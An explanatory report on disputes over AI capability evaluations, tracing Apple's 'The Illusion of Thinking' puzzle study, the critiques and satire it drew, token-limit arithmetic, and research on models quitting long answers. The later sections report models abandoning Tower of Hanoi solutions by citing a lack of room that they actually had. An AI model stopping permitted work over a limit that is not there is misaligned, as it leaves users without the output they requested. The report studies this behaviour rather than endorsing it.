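# How machine learning researchers settle disputes over what AI models can do

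## What does it mean to dispute what an AI model can do?

Machine learning researchers find out what an AI model can do mainly by giving it tasks and scoring its answers. A capability finding is a published claim, based on such a test, that a model or class of models can or cannot do a kind of task. An example is "Language models can solve grade-school mathematics problems." Other researchers often respond that the test was flawed. In 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the models they tested almost never solved certain puzzles above a certain size. Critics objected to the length of the answers required, to puzzles that had no solution, and to the scoring. Critics also dispute positive findings, arguing that a model passed a test without having the ability the testers credited it with.

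Researchers have no agreed set of rules for settling these disputes. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Most disputes are therefore about the details of one test, and readers need a few terms to follow them.

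### What a test consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use as a proxy for some broader ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the stored one.

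Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure. It can fail when, for example, a test takes its questions from an exam that bans calculators. The numbers in those questions keep the arithmetic easy, so, as Bean and colleagues point out, a high score would not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Only 53.4 percent of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report results as if the score and the capability were the same thing.

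Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. A model may receive the word "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", an example from *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have mental states. According to OpenAI's help pages, an English token is roughly three-quarters of a word. An output limit is the largest number of tokens a model may write in one response. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Models overview* listed a limit of 64,000 tokens for two models and 128,000 for a third. At the ratio Anthropic gives for the third model, 128,000 tokens is around 71,000 words. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. The intermediate steps use tokens too, even when the user never sees them.

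Elicitation means the prompts, tools, settings and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do, and it can change a score greatly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of one class of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt.

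An evaluation artifact is a result caused by how someone built, ran or scored a test, rather than by the ability they meant to measure. For example, an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a series of actions) may be able to complete a task on the web but fail because it runs into a CAPTCHA, one of the cases mentioned in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026).

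### Why successes and failures count differently

A sound success shows that a model has an ability, so a completed task sets a lower bound on what the system can do. A failure shows only that the model failed under the elicitation used. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, it sets no upper bound, because more training, better tools or different prompting might turn the failure into a success. Treating the 5 percent as GPT-4 Turbo's ceiling would have underestimated the model by a factor of fourteen.

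One success can be enough to refute a claim that AI models can't do something. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, and the agent did so with a single avoidable human intervention. But they warn that a one-off success may show that a task is feasible while providing little evidence of how a typical attempt would go.

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A student can pass a test by cheating, or know the material and fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that people who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely to good scores, and treat bad scores as evidence that the model lacks the competence. One case they discuss is a comparison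 of humans and models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. The humans had instructions, training and feedback beforehand, while the models were given only the task. When Andrew Lampinen re-examined the comparison and put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better.

A failure can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, but *Deflating Deflationism* reasonably holds that it supports this inference only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having the ability. Suppose a model without the ability always fails a test. If a model with the ability would fail it one time in ten, a failure multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by ten. If the answer format would make a capable model fail nine times in ten, a failure multiplies those odds by only about 1.1. Repeating the test a thousand times in the same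 bad format doesn't help, but varying the test does. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since ambiguous wording or a fault in reading the answer could explain it. It locates a weakness only where a model fails consistently across many similar items.

Barnett and Thiergart are stricter because they write about catastrophic risk, where one overlooked ability could cause great harm. A researcher who wants the best current account of a model, and can revise it later, has less reason to demand proof that no elicitation method would ever reveal an ability.

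### How an artifact spoils either inference

Artifacts can produce false successes as easily as false failures. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give two conditions for inferring ability from a score. An agent should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the ability in question, and the scorer should report a success if and only if the agent solved the task. Either condition can fail in both directions, since an agent might solve the task without the ability or have the ability and be unable to solve it, and the scorer might accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one.

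τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has counted doing nothing as success. Some of its airline tasks are requests that cannot be fulfilled, such as a change to a nonrefundable ticket, and the agent should recognize this and decline. The scoring also gave credit to an agent that returned only empty responses. That agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

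Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that developers long used to compare their models, could both understate and overstate what a model can do. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found material flaws in 82 of them, or 59.4 percent. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems the model had trouble with, but the 82 flawed problems alone make up about 16 percent of the 500. Many of the hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected code that worked. OpenAI also found that every leading model it probed could reproduce the published fix or the wording of the problem for some tasks,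 which means that the model had been trained on them, a flaw researchers call contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

The two kinds of error do not cancel out. A score of 80 percent on such a benchmark does not show how many passes came from memory or how many failures came from bad tests.

Elicitation can also create false successes. Testers who adjust their prompts until the score rises, and then report the score on the same questions, have partly fitted the prompts to those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, Japan and the European Union. It recommends tuning on one set of questions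 and reporting results on another that the testers have not looked at.

### Three questions that disputes run together

People who dispute a finding about what an AI model can do may disagree about whether the numbers are right, whether the test measures the ability in question, or whether the result holds for models in general.

Disputes over whether the numbers are right are the easiest of these to settle, because another team can rerun the test and check the scoring by hand. But only 16 percent of the benchmark papers in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot easily tell a real difference from noise. Two companies that host the same model may also run it with different settings, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns can materially change its capabilities.

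Researchers can report correct results and still draw the wrong conclusion about what a model can do. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry". But a model that receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" has no direct view of its letters, and *Deflating Deflationism* likens the error to a limit of perception more than of thought. That objection weakens the claim that these models cannot reason, but not the finding that they miscount letters. Replicating the wrong counts would not help decide between the two descriptions, though authors under attack sometimes offer a replication as if it did.

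Another step is generalizing from the models tested to models in general. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. They estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the specific models tested. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. By their main estimate, the median gap was larger than the one between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. That estimate assumes that tests with no reported date were run 180 days before publication; among the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was about a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model, but they do show that many papers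 draw conclusions about more than the models they tested.

### How a dispute can end

A dispute may end when researchers withdraw their claim. OpenAI did this in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, retracting its advice to use a benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro after estimating that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Researchers may instead correct the test or the figures and leave the rest of the work standing. The two sides may also settle on a narrower claim. When a paper seemed to show that ChatGPT was getting worse, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) proposed that its behavior had changed in response to certain prompts, with no evidence of lost capability. Or someone may run the experiment again, under the same or deliberately changed conditions, and both sides accept the result. A finding may also stop applying because newer models behave differently. Bowman (2021),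 in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that the language model BERT scored slightly below chance on a test of commonsense reasoning, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96 percent. Finally, everyone may stop working on the question before anyone has answered it.

In the rest of this report, a dispute counts as settled when both sides, or nearly everyone who works on the question, accept the same account of the result. An argument can also stop without being settled, because a newer model makes it outdated or because researchers lose interest. DeBERTa's score, for example, doesn't explain why BERT failed.

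### How a finding travels

Most findings first appear on the open archive arXiv as preprints, which are papers that no journal or conference has yet reviewed. Researchers discuss them on social media within days, and the press may pick them up from there. Conference reviewers usually judge the papers months later, and other papers may cite the findings for years. A correction can come at any of these stages, and it may not reach the people who saw the original finding.

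Details of a study tend to get lost as its findings are repeated. In an invented example from Gringras and Salahshoor, researchers test the small model GPT-4o mini on clinical diagnosis without tools or web search. In the abstract, the result becomes a conclusion that language models fail at diagnosis, and in the headline it becomes "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Bowman documents a real case involving citations. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that small automatic additions to a text could fool the reading-comprehension systems of the day. By 2019, newer systems had halved the error rate on those altered texts, yet a prominent 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed the limits of language models, and found that none had tested a model released after the summer of 2019.

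## What did "The Illusion of Thinking" claim, and who answered it?

In early 2025 reasoning models scored better than ordinary language models on mathematics benchmarks, and it was not clear why. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) listed three possible reasons. The models might have seen more of the benchmark questions during training, used more tokens on each answer, or learned to reason through their training.

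"The Illusion of Thinking", by six researchers at Apple, questioned whether the usual benchmarks could separate these explanations. One reason was a pattern in results from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, which suggests that the 2025 questions were easier, but the models did worse on them, possibly because the older questions had leaked into the training data. So the researchers turned to puzzles that they could make larger or smaller without changing the rules, and posted their results as a preprint on 7 June 2025.

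### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colors, and the two colors must swap sides. Checkers can only move forward, by sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other color, and the shortest solution has (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.

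River Crossing starts with n actors and their n agents on one bank, with a boat that holds two or three people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern and may move only the top block of a stack.

Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with a closely related model that answers directly. The team ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its "thinking" mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek's R1 with the same company's standard model, V3. They picked these because both companies let users see the intermediate steps. OpenAI hid the steps of its models, so the team used o3-mini mainly to compare accuracy.

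"The Illusion of Thinking" analyzed 25 answers for each model and puzzle size, leaving out any that did not follow the requested format. It allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. The model had to list every move, and a program then carried out the moves in order and checked each against the rules. One illegal move made the answer wrong, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

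### What the models did

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds failed almost every time, which Shojaee and colleagues called a "complete accuracy collapse". The pattern held when they gave both models in a pair the same total number of tokens, which let the standard model make more attempts, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded.

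The drop could be steep. On Tower of Hanoi, R1 succeeded in 18.2 percent of its attempts with eight disks and in none with nine. According to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who publicized the study, Claude was right less than 80 percent of the time with seven disks and almost never with eight.

The number of moves a puzzle takes does not explain where the models failed. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. With ten disks, its first mistake often came around move 100, while in River Crossing it came by about the fourth or fifth move. "The Illusion of Thinking" suggested that the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs, so the models might have had little to memorize. If that is right, a puzzle's familiarity matters as much as its size, and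 a curve of accuracy against size reflects both.

Two other results surprised Shojaee and colleagues more. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more intermediate steps, but near the point of collapse they wrote fewer, although they were still far below their token limit. The researchers took this as a sign of a limit on how far extra computation can help such models.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested models with an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. The researchers had expected that following an algorithm would take much less work than finding one, so they were also surprised when accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks.

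"The Illusion of Thinking" also examined Claude's intermediate steps to see when correct solutions appeared. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the answer early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On harder puzzles it found the answer late, and on the hardest it never found it. This part of the study covered only one model, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning models in general than the accuracy results are.

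*The Illusion of Thinking* went beyond puzzles to reasoning in general, saying its findings "reveal fundamental limitations in current models", which fail to develop "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". A closing note acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. Iman Mirzadeh, who led the work with Parshin Shojaee, was blunter in a message that Marcus published in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*. Mirzadeh granted that people have limits too, but argued from what the team saw in the models' intermediate steps that "their process is not logical and intelligent".

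### The first week

Readers on social media soon generalized a result about a handful of models and four puzzles to all of AI. Ruben Hassid, the founder of a company that sells an AI writing tool, wrote that "Apple just proved" that these models "don't actually reason at all", in a post that the technology news site VentureBeat quoted. The preprint had come out just before Apple's annual developer conference, and some people suspected that Apple, which lagged in AI, was talking down its rivals, though its motives don't affect whether the puzzles were sound.

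The objections to the experiments themselves also began on social media. An anonymous machine learning researcher who posts on X as @scaling01 argued that no model could write out the solution for more than 13 disks, because the list of moves would be too long. VentureBeat's reporter publicly asked the authors why they had not tested people on the same puzzles, but had no answer when the article came out.

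Alex Lawsen gathered several of these objections into a comment paper dated 10 June, three days after the preprint. Lawsen worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, an American funding organization, and had Claude Opus, at the time Anthropic's most advanced model, do most of the writing. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main complaints:

- The answers to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles risked exceeding the models' output limits.
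- The automatic scoring could not tell a model that was unable to solve a puzzle from one that declined to write out thousands of moves.
- River Crossing with six or more pairs has no solution when the boat holds three, yet the models got a zero for not solving it.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, rather than list the moves directly. Lawsen reported "very high accuracy" but gave no figures, explaining in a footnote that the budget was too small to run enough trials for a proper statistical sample.

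Few outlets reported that footnote. VentureBeat presented the comment as a serious rebuttal and said the new format "eliminated the collapse entirely", although Lawsen had tried it on only one of the four puzzles. The first version of RCR Wireless' *Anthropic fires back* treated the comment as Anthropic's official reply to Apple, an understandable mistake, since the title page listed "C. Opus, Anthropic" as the first author. The outlet later added a note that C. Opus was a language model and that Anthropic had not written the paper.

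### A joke with a correct objection in it

Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke and had explained this publicly by 16 June. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes a passage from the explanation. An experienced researcher had told Lawsen that conferences regularly receive submissions of about this quality, so even an expert could not easily have told the satire from papers submitted in earnest. Lawsen admitted to having "messed up". The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that the comment was full of errors and that Lawsen had found the attention "kind of scary".

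People kept using the paper after the news. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that many were still passing it around as if it were real. By 21 June someone had written a reply to the reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Its abstract, reprinted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025), calls Lawsen's comment "a compelling critique".

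Marcus treated the joke as a point in Apple's favor. Kellogg noticed that it also "contained real legit problems with the Apple paper", which Marcus passed over. Who raised the question, and why, does not affect whether six pairs can cross a river in a boat for three. On 20 November Apple posted a version of its paper without the crossings that Lawsen had called impossible. An Austin machine learning journal club also discussed the paper that month. In the club's write-up, Shin (2025) cited the comment as the work of Anthropic researchers, then apologized on 26 November and explained that it was satire and "not genuine research".

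Lawsen's own conduct makes the comment harder to classify, because Lawsen went on to correct it as one would correct a serious paper. The revised version differs from the first in several ways:

- Lawsen is the only author. A note explains that Claude had earned first place but that arXiv's rules do not allow a model to be an author.
- The first version assumed that a model would write out its whole list of moves again at every step. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, so the new estimate counts only the final list. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the largest tower a model has room to solve rises from six or seven disks to twelve or thirteen.
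- The first version gave a figure of five tokens per move while its formula used ten. The revision uses ten throughout.
- The first version concluded that models "cannot output more tokens than their context limits allow". In the revision they "have some awareness of their own context limits".

The second of these changes ruled out the comment's original explanation, because a model with room for twelve disks cannot be failing at eight or nine for lack of room. Lawsen proposed instead that the models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have, and held that the "high-level conclusion remains unchanged". This new hypothesis is about how models behave rather than about arithmetic, and the comment offers much less evidence for it. The complaint about River Crossing and the experiment with programs did not change.

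### The serious arguments in June

Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote a serious critique titled *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. Chan placed the preprint in a long line of work on the limits of language models, and noted that later, larger models had overcome some of those limits. Chan argued that the preprint was no "bombshell dropped out of the blue" and that one more such paper should not change anyone's mind very much.

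Chan also rejected the choice between real reasoning and memorized patterns. People catch a ball using learned rules of thumb rather than by solving equations, and nobody concludes that they don't understand how balls move. According to The Decoder, Chan saw "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models" that wrote less when the puzzles got large. A person asked to write out more than 32,000 moves by hand might also look for a way around it. This reading is plausible for 15 disks but less convincing for River Crossing with three pairs, where a full answer fits on a few lines.

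Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, took the other side. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks do badly on problems unlike those in their training data, and he saw the preprint as confirmation. He had by far the largest audience. More than 150,000 people read his first post, and the Guardian published an adaptation of it.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus then answered the objections made by mid-June. Some people had dismissed the Apple paper merely because its first author, Shojaee, was an intern. Marcus replied that Shojaee was a doctoral student with a good publication record, that four of the six authors had doctorates, and that what mattered was the quality of the work.

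Marcus conceded that the longest answers would not fit within some models' output limits, and that "the authors should have addressed that". But he pointed out that the models already failed with eight disks, where the 255 moves fit easily. This is a good reply, and Apple's authors later made it too.

Marcus conceded that many people would also fail the puzzle with eight disks, but replied that we build computers to do what people can't. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't answer the objection. If people who understand the puzzle still make mistakes with eight disks, then a model's mistakes are weak evidence that it doesn't understand the puzzle.

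Some critics expected larger models to do better. Marcus agreed that they might, but pointed out that nobody can tell in advance which model is large enough for a given problem. A model that handles six disks and fails at eight gives its user a false sense of safety. Some also noted that the models can solve the puzzles by writing code. Marcus answered that this supports his long-standing proposal to combine neural networks with conventional programs, and that the study was meant to test what models can do unaided.

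Other critics said that four puzzles were too few and that one was flawed. Marcus pointed to other studies with similar results, including one from the software company Salesforce in which models succeeded only 35 percent of the time in multi-turn conversations. Such studies support the view that the models of 2025 were unreliable, but they can't show that the models in Apple's study failed for the reason Apple gave, because a model can fail at a sales task and a disk puzzle for different reasons.

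The last objection was that everyone already knew these models generalize poorly. Marcus replied by asking why so many people then expect them to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

Marcus saw the whole dispute as being about AGI, but not everyone wanted to argue about that. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, linked to Marcus's post in a short post of his own on 15 June, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (Willison, 2025). He thought the preprint had received "way more attention than it warranted". He cared whether language models were useful, and found them so whether or not they could solve Tower of Hanoi. Neither man disputed the other's facts, but Marcus replied that being useful does not make claims of imminent AGI true.

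### What Apple changed

In July, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) returned to Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing with new experiments. Apple's authors revised their preprint on 18 July and again on 20 November. The November text is the version for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, which lists the paper among its 2025 posters. An appendix titled "Response to Main Criticisms" addresses five objections without naming who made them.

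| | June 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on large puzzles | "collapsing to zero" | "collapsing to near-zero" |
| What the abstract says the results raise | "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities" | "questions about their reasoning capabilities" |
| Fall in reasoning tokens | "a consistent pattern across all three reasoning models" | "a common pattern across most experiments" |
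| Tower of Hanoi | Includes towers of 15 disks and more | No more than 12 disks |
| River Crossing | Includes six pairs and more | Fewer than six pairs |
| Puzzles tried with an algorithm in the prompt | Tower of Hanoi | Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping |
| Test of R1 with random variation switched off | None | Added for all four puzzles |

The two cuts remove the cases that critics had attacked most. Shojaee and colleagues explained that they dropped the tallest towers because of concerns about output length. They were less direct about the crossings. They wrote that the puzzle needs a boat for four when there are six or more pairs, which makes it "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities", but they did not state that the versions they had tested could not be solved.

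They also partly conceded a point about puzzle complexity. Lawsen had argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since every move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. In November they wrote that they use complexity mostly to track a model's performance "within each puzzle setting rather than between the puzzles". They added that how well a model performs depends more on the solutions it was trained on than on how computationally hard the problem is.

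The new experiment with Checker Jumping answered people who suspected that Tower of Hanoi was a special case. Models may have memorized the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, in which case supplying it again would not help. Checker Jumping is less familiar, and supplying the algorithm made no real difference there either. The paper describes both tests as "requiring only execution". That is accurate for Tower of Hanoi, whose algorithm generates the right moves one after another. It is somewhat overstated for Checker Jumping, because that algorithm has the model try possible moves and back up when it gets stuck, so the model still has to search.

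They answered the objection that models should have been allowed to write code by saying that using a tool is not the same as understanding a problem. They compared the objection to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand when software could do it. Marcus had used the same comparison in June.

"The Illusion of Thinking" narrowed its central claim only slightly in the November version. The words "crucial" and "true" are gone from the last line of the abstract, zero has become near-zero, and the fall in reasoning tokens is now described as happening in most experiments rather than as a rule. The title is the same, the abstract still reports a "complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities", and the text still holds that reasoning models run into "the same fundamental limitations" as standard ones. Shojaee and colleagues removed some of their data but kept almost all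 of their conclusion, arguing that the collapse sets in at sizes well below the ones they removed. In September 2026, the paper's page on Apple's website still carried the June 2025 abstract.

### Each side at its best

Apple's argument is strongest if we set aside the tallest Tower of Hanoi puzzles and the river crossings that have no solution. Claude could not get three pairs across a river, which can be done in 11 moves. It solved the five-disk tower almost perfectly but nearly always failed with eight disks, even though the solution fit well within its output limit, and giving it the procedure did not help. The same procedure solves both sizes, so someone who understands it for five disks also understands it for eight. Claude may therefore never have had a general method, and a model's good scores on small problems don't reliably predict how it will do on larger ones.

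The critics' case is stronger without Lawsen's original arithmetic. The test required hundreds of moves in plain text, with no errors and no tools, and many people who understand Tower of Hanoi would fail it. Models that failed could, at least in Lawsen's few trials, write a correct program for a much taller tower. On this view, the study found that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures without tools. Chan and Lawsen could accept that and still deny that it shows a fundamental limit on reasoning.

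On Tower of Hanoi, much of the dispute is over whether reasoning includes following a known procedure without mistakes. Mirzadeh and Marcus think it does. River Crossing with three pairs is harder for the critics to explain, because the solution is too short for output length to matter and leaves little room for small errors to add up. Lawsen partly answers this in his comment by arguing that a puzzle with a short solution can require more search than one with a long solution. Apple's authors replied in November that with only three pairs there is very little to search.

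## Did the models fail because they ran out of room to write?

Most of the models in Apple's study could not have solved the Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks, because the list of moves is longer than their output limit. But they were already failing at eight or nine disks, where the list uses less than a tenth of that limit. Some critics have therefore argued that the models stopped early although they could have continued, or that a model should get credit for writing a program that solves the puzzle.

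### How many tokens an answer takes

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and so the length of the answer. Shojaee and colleagues asked the models to write each move as three numbers in brackets: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Lawsen estimates in the revised comment that each move takes about 10 tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens if the model writes the list once | Tokens if it rewrites the list after every move |
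|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,160 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | about 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 336 million |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 5.4 billion |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens, enough for a Tower of Hanoi solution with 12 disks but not 13. OpenAI's o3-mini could write 100,000, according to Lawsen, which is enough for 13 disks but not 14. These limits on the number of disks don't depend much on exactly how many tokens each move takes. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimate 8 tokens per move, and at that rate 13 disks would need 65,528 tokens, still slightly too many for Claude and R1. An eight-disk solution would exceed their limit only if each move took about 250 tokens.

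The intermediate steps use up tokens too. Khan and colleagues, three Pfizer employees writing in a personal capacity, estimated from Apple's charts that these steps take 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for moderately hard puzzles. The answer for 12 disks would then only just fit. Apple also told the models in its prompt to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution while thinking. A model that wrote the list once while thinking and again as its answer would need about 82,000 tokens for 12 disks, so the practical limit may have been 11 disks. With eight disks, though, there was room for 25 copies of the list.

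Khan and colleagues call a collapse at around 13 disks "mathematically inevitable", which is right for a limit of 64,000 tokens. But they are wrong to claim that this matches the point where the models Apple tested failed. Those models collapsed at eight or nine disks, so Apple's researchers lost little when they dropped the towers above 12 disks in November.

### How the comment arrived at a lower ceiling

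The first version of Lawsen's comment estimated that models would run out of tokens near the puzzle size at which they failed, because it assumed that a model would rewrite its whole list of moves at every step, writing one move, then two, then three. For M moves, that makes M(M + 1)/2 entries, or about 5M^2 tokens at 10 tokens each, which is the formula in the comment. A limit of 64,000 tokens then allows about 113 moves, enough for six disks but not for seven.

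The comment gave the limit as seven or eight disks for Claude and R1 and eight for o3-mini, but its own formula gives six for Claude and R1 and seven for o3-mini. Lawsen concluded that the reported collapse was "consistent with these constraints".

Apple's test did not require a model to rewrite the list after each move. Lawsen may have got that idea from the instruction to include a complete list with each solution explored, but a model might explore only a few solutions. Apple's results also contradict the assumption. Shojaee and colleagues report accuracy above 50 percent on towers that take around a hundred moves, which have seven disks. If the formula were right, a seven-disk solution would have taken about 81,000 tokens, and Claude and R1 could never have produced one. Once Lawsen dropped the assumption, length alone could no longer explain the collapse.

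### Did the models stop on purpose?

Lawsen's remaining argument was that the models could have continued but stopped because they misjudged how much room they had. The evidence was an output that @scaling01, the anonymous researcher on X, captured while rerunning the puzzle. In it, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

Others interpret the drop in intermediate steps on large puzzles similarly. Khan and colleagues compare it to a person who sees that a task would take thousands of moves and sensibly gives up. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes it as a possible sign that the models recognized they could not finish. Lawsen's argument, however, requires that the models could have finished, and a model that stops because it cannot finish has still reached a limit.

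Shojaee and colleagues answered by checking where the models made their first wrong move. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 of 255, or around move 50 according to another passage in the paper. A model that stops to save space should leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. By move 40 it has written only about 400 tokens of its answer, so reaching the limit doesn't explain a wrong move there.

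In *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, a small model failed with plenty of room left to write. Qwen3-4B, running without a thinking mode, had to solve a seven-disk tower, which takes 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one, continued with invalid moves, and at move 63 wrote that all the disks had arrived. Its output did not mention length. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on nine puzzles, attributes such collapses to models losing track of the puzzle's state, in this case which disks are on which peg.

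The early errors are weaker evidence against the idea that models put less effort into long problems. The economist Kevin Bryan argued for this idea in a comment quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, a blog post about the Apple paper. Someone with five minutes for a problem that needs an hour will probably give an approximate answer, and Bryan said that developers train reasoning models to do the same. If he is right, a model would use fewer thinking tokens on a longer problem and make its first mistake sooner.

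Apple's figures only partly fit this explanation. The shortest solutions for ten and 12 disks both begin with the same 255 moves that solve eight disks, because the solver has to move the top eight disks to the third peg before touching the ninth. Yet Claude got past move 100 with ten disks, while with eight it typically made its first error before move 50, as it sometimes did with 12. Reduced effort might explain why it failed sooner with 12 disks than with ten, but not why it failed sooner with eight. Chance may account for some of the difference, since Shojaee and colleagues had 25 answers per size and found that the position of the first error varied a lot.

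Apple's analysis may also have missed some cases where models stopped early, because it left out answers in the wrong format. If a model didn't write a list at all, its answer might not have been among the 25.

### A direct test of early stopping

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give up because of an answer's length. The MIT team gave six reasoning models 270 Tower of Hanoi problems with no more than 12 disks, so that the answers fit within the models' limits. A panel of language models searched the intermediate steps for statements such as "exceeds my capacity". The researchers attributed a failure to "context anxiety" if the model abandoned the puzzle and cited a lack of room, and to a lack of capability if it attempted the puzzle and got it wrong.

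| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up over length |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two models at the top were also the two main reasoning models in Apple's study, and both gave up on nearly all of the hardest problems. This is much better evidence for Lawsen's hypothesis than one captured output. But giving up became more common as the towers grew, so these overall shares don't show how often the models gave up at eight disks, where the collapse began. A model that cited length in its output when it stopped might also have failed if it had continued. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely gave up, and most of their failures were wrong answers.

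Igbinedion and colleagues then tested whether training could change the behavior. They trained a model on correct solutions that contained no such complaint, and it gave up less than half as often. It was also more accurate than a model trained on all the correct solutions, including those with complaints. Some of the solutions came from stronger models, so the trained model may also have learned better methods. Even so, the comparison suggests that at least some of the failures came from a habit that training can change.

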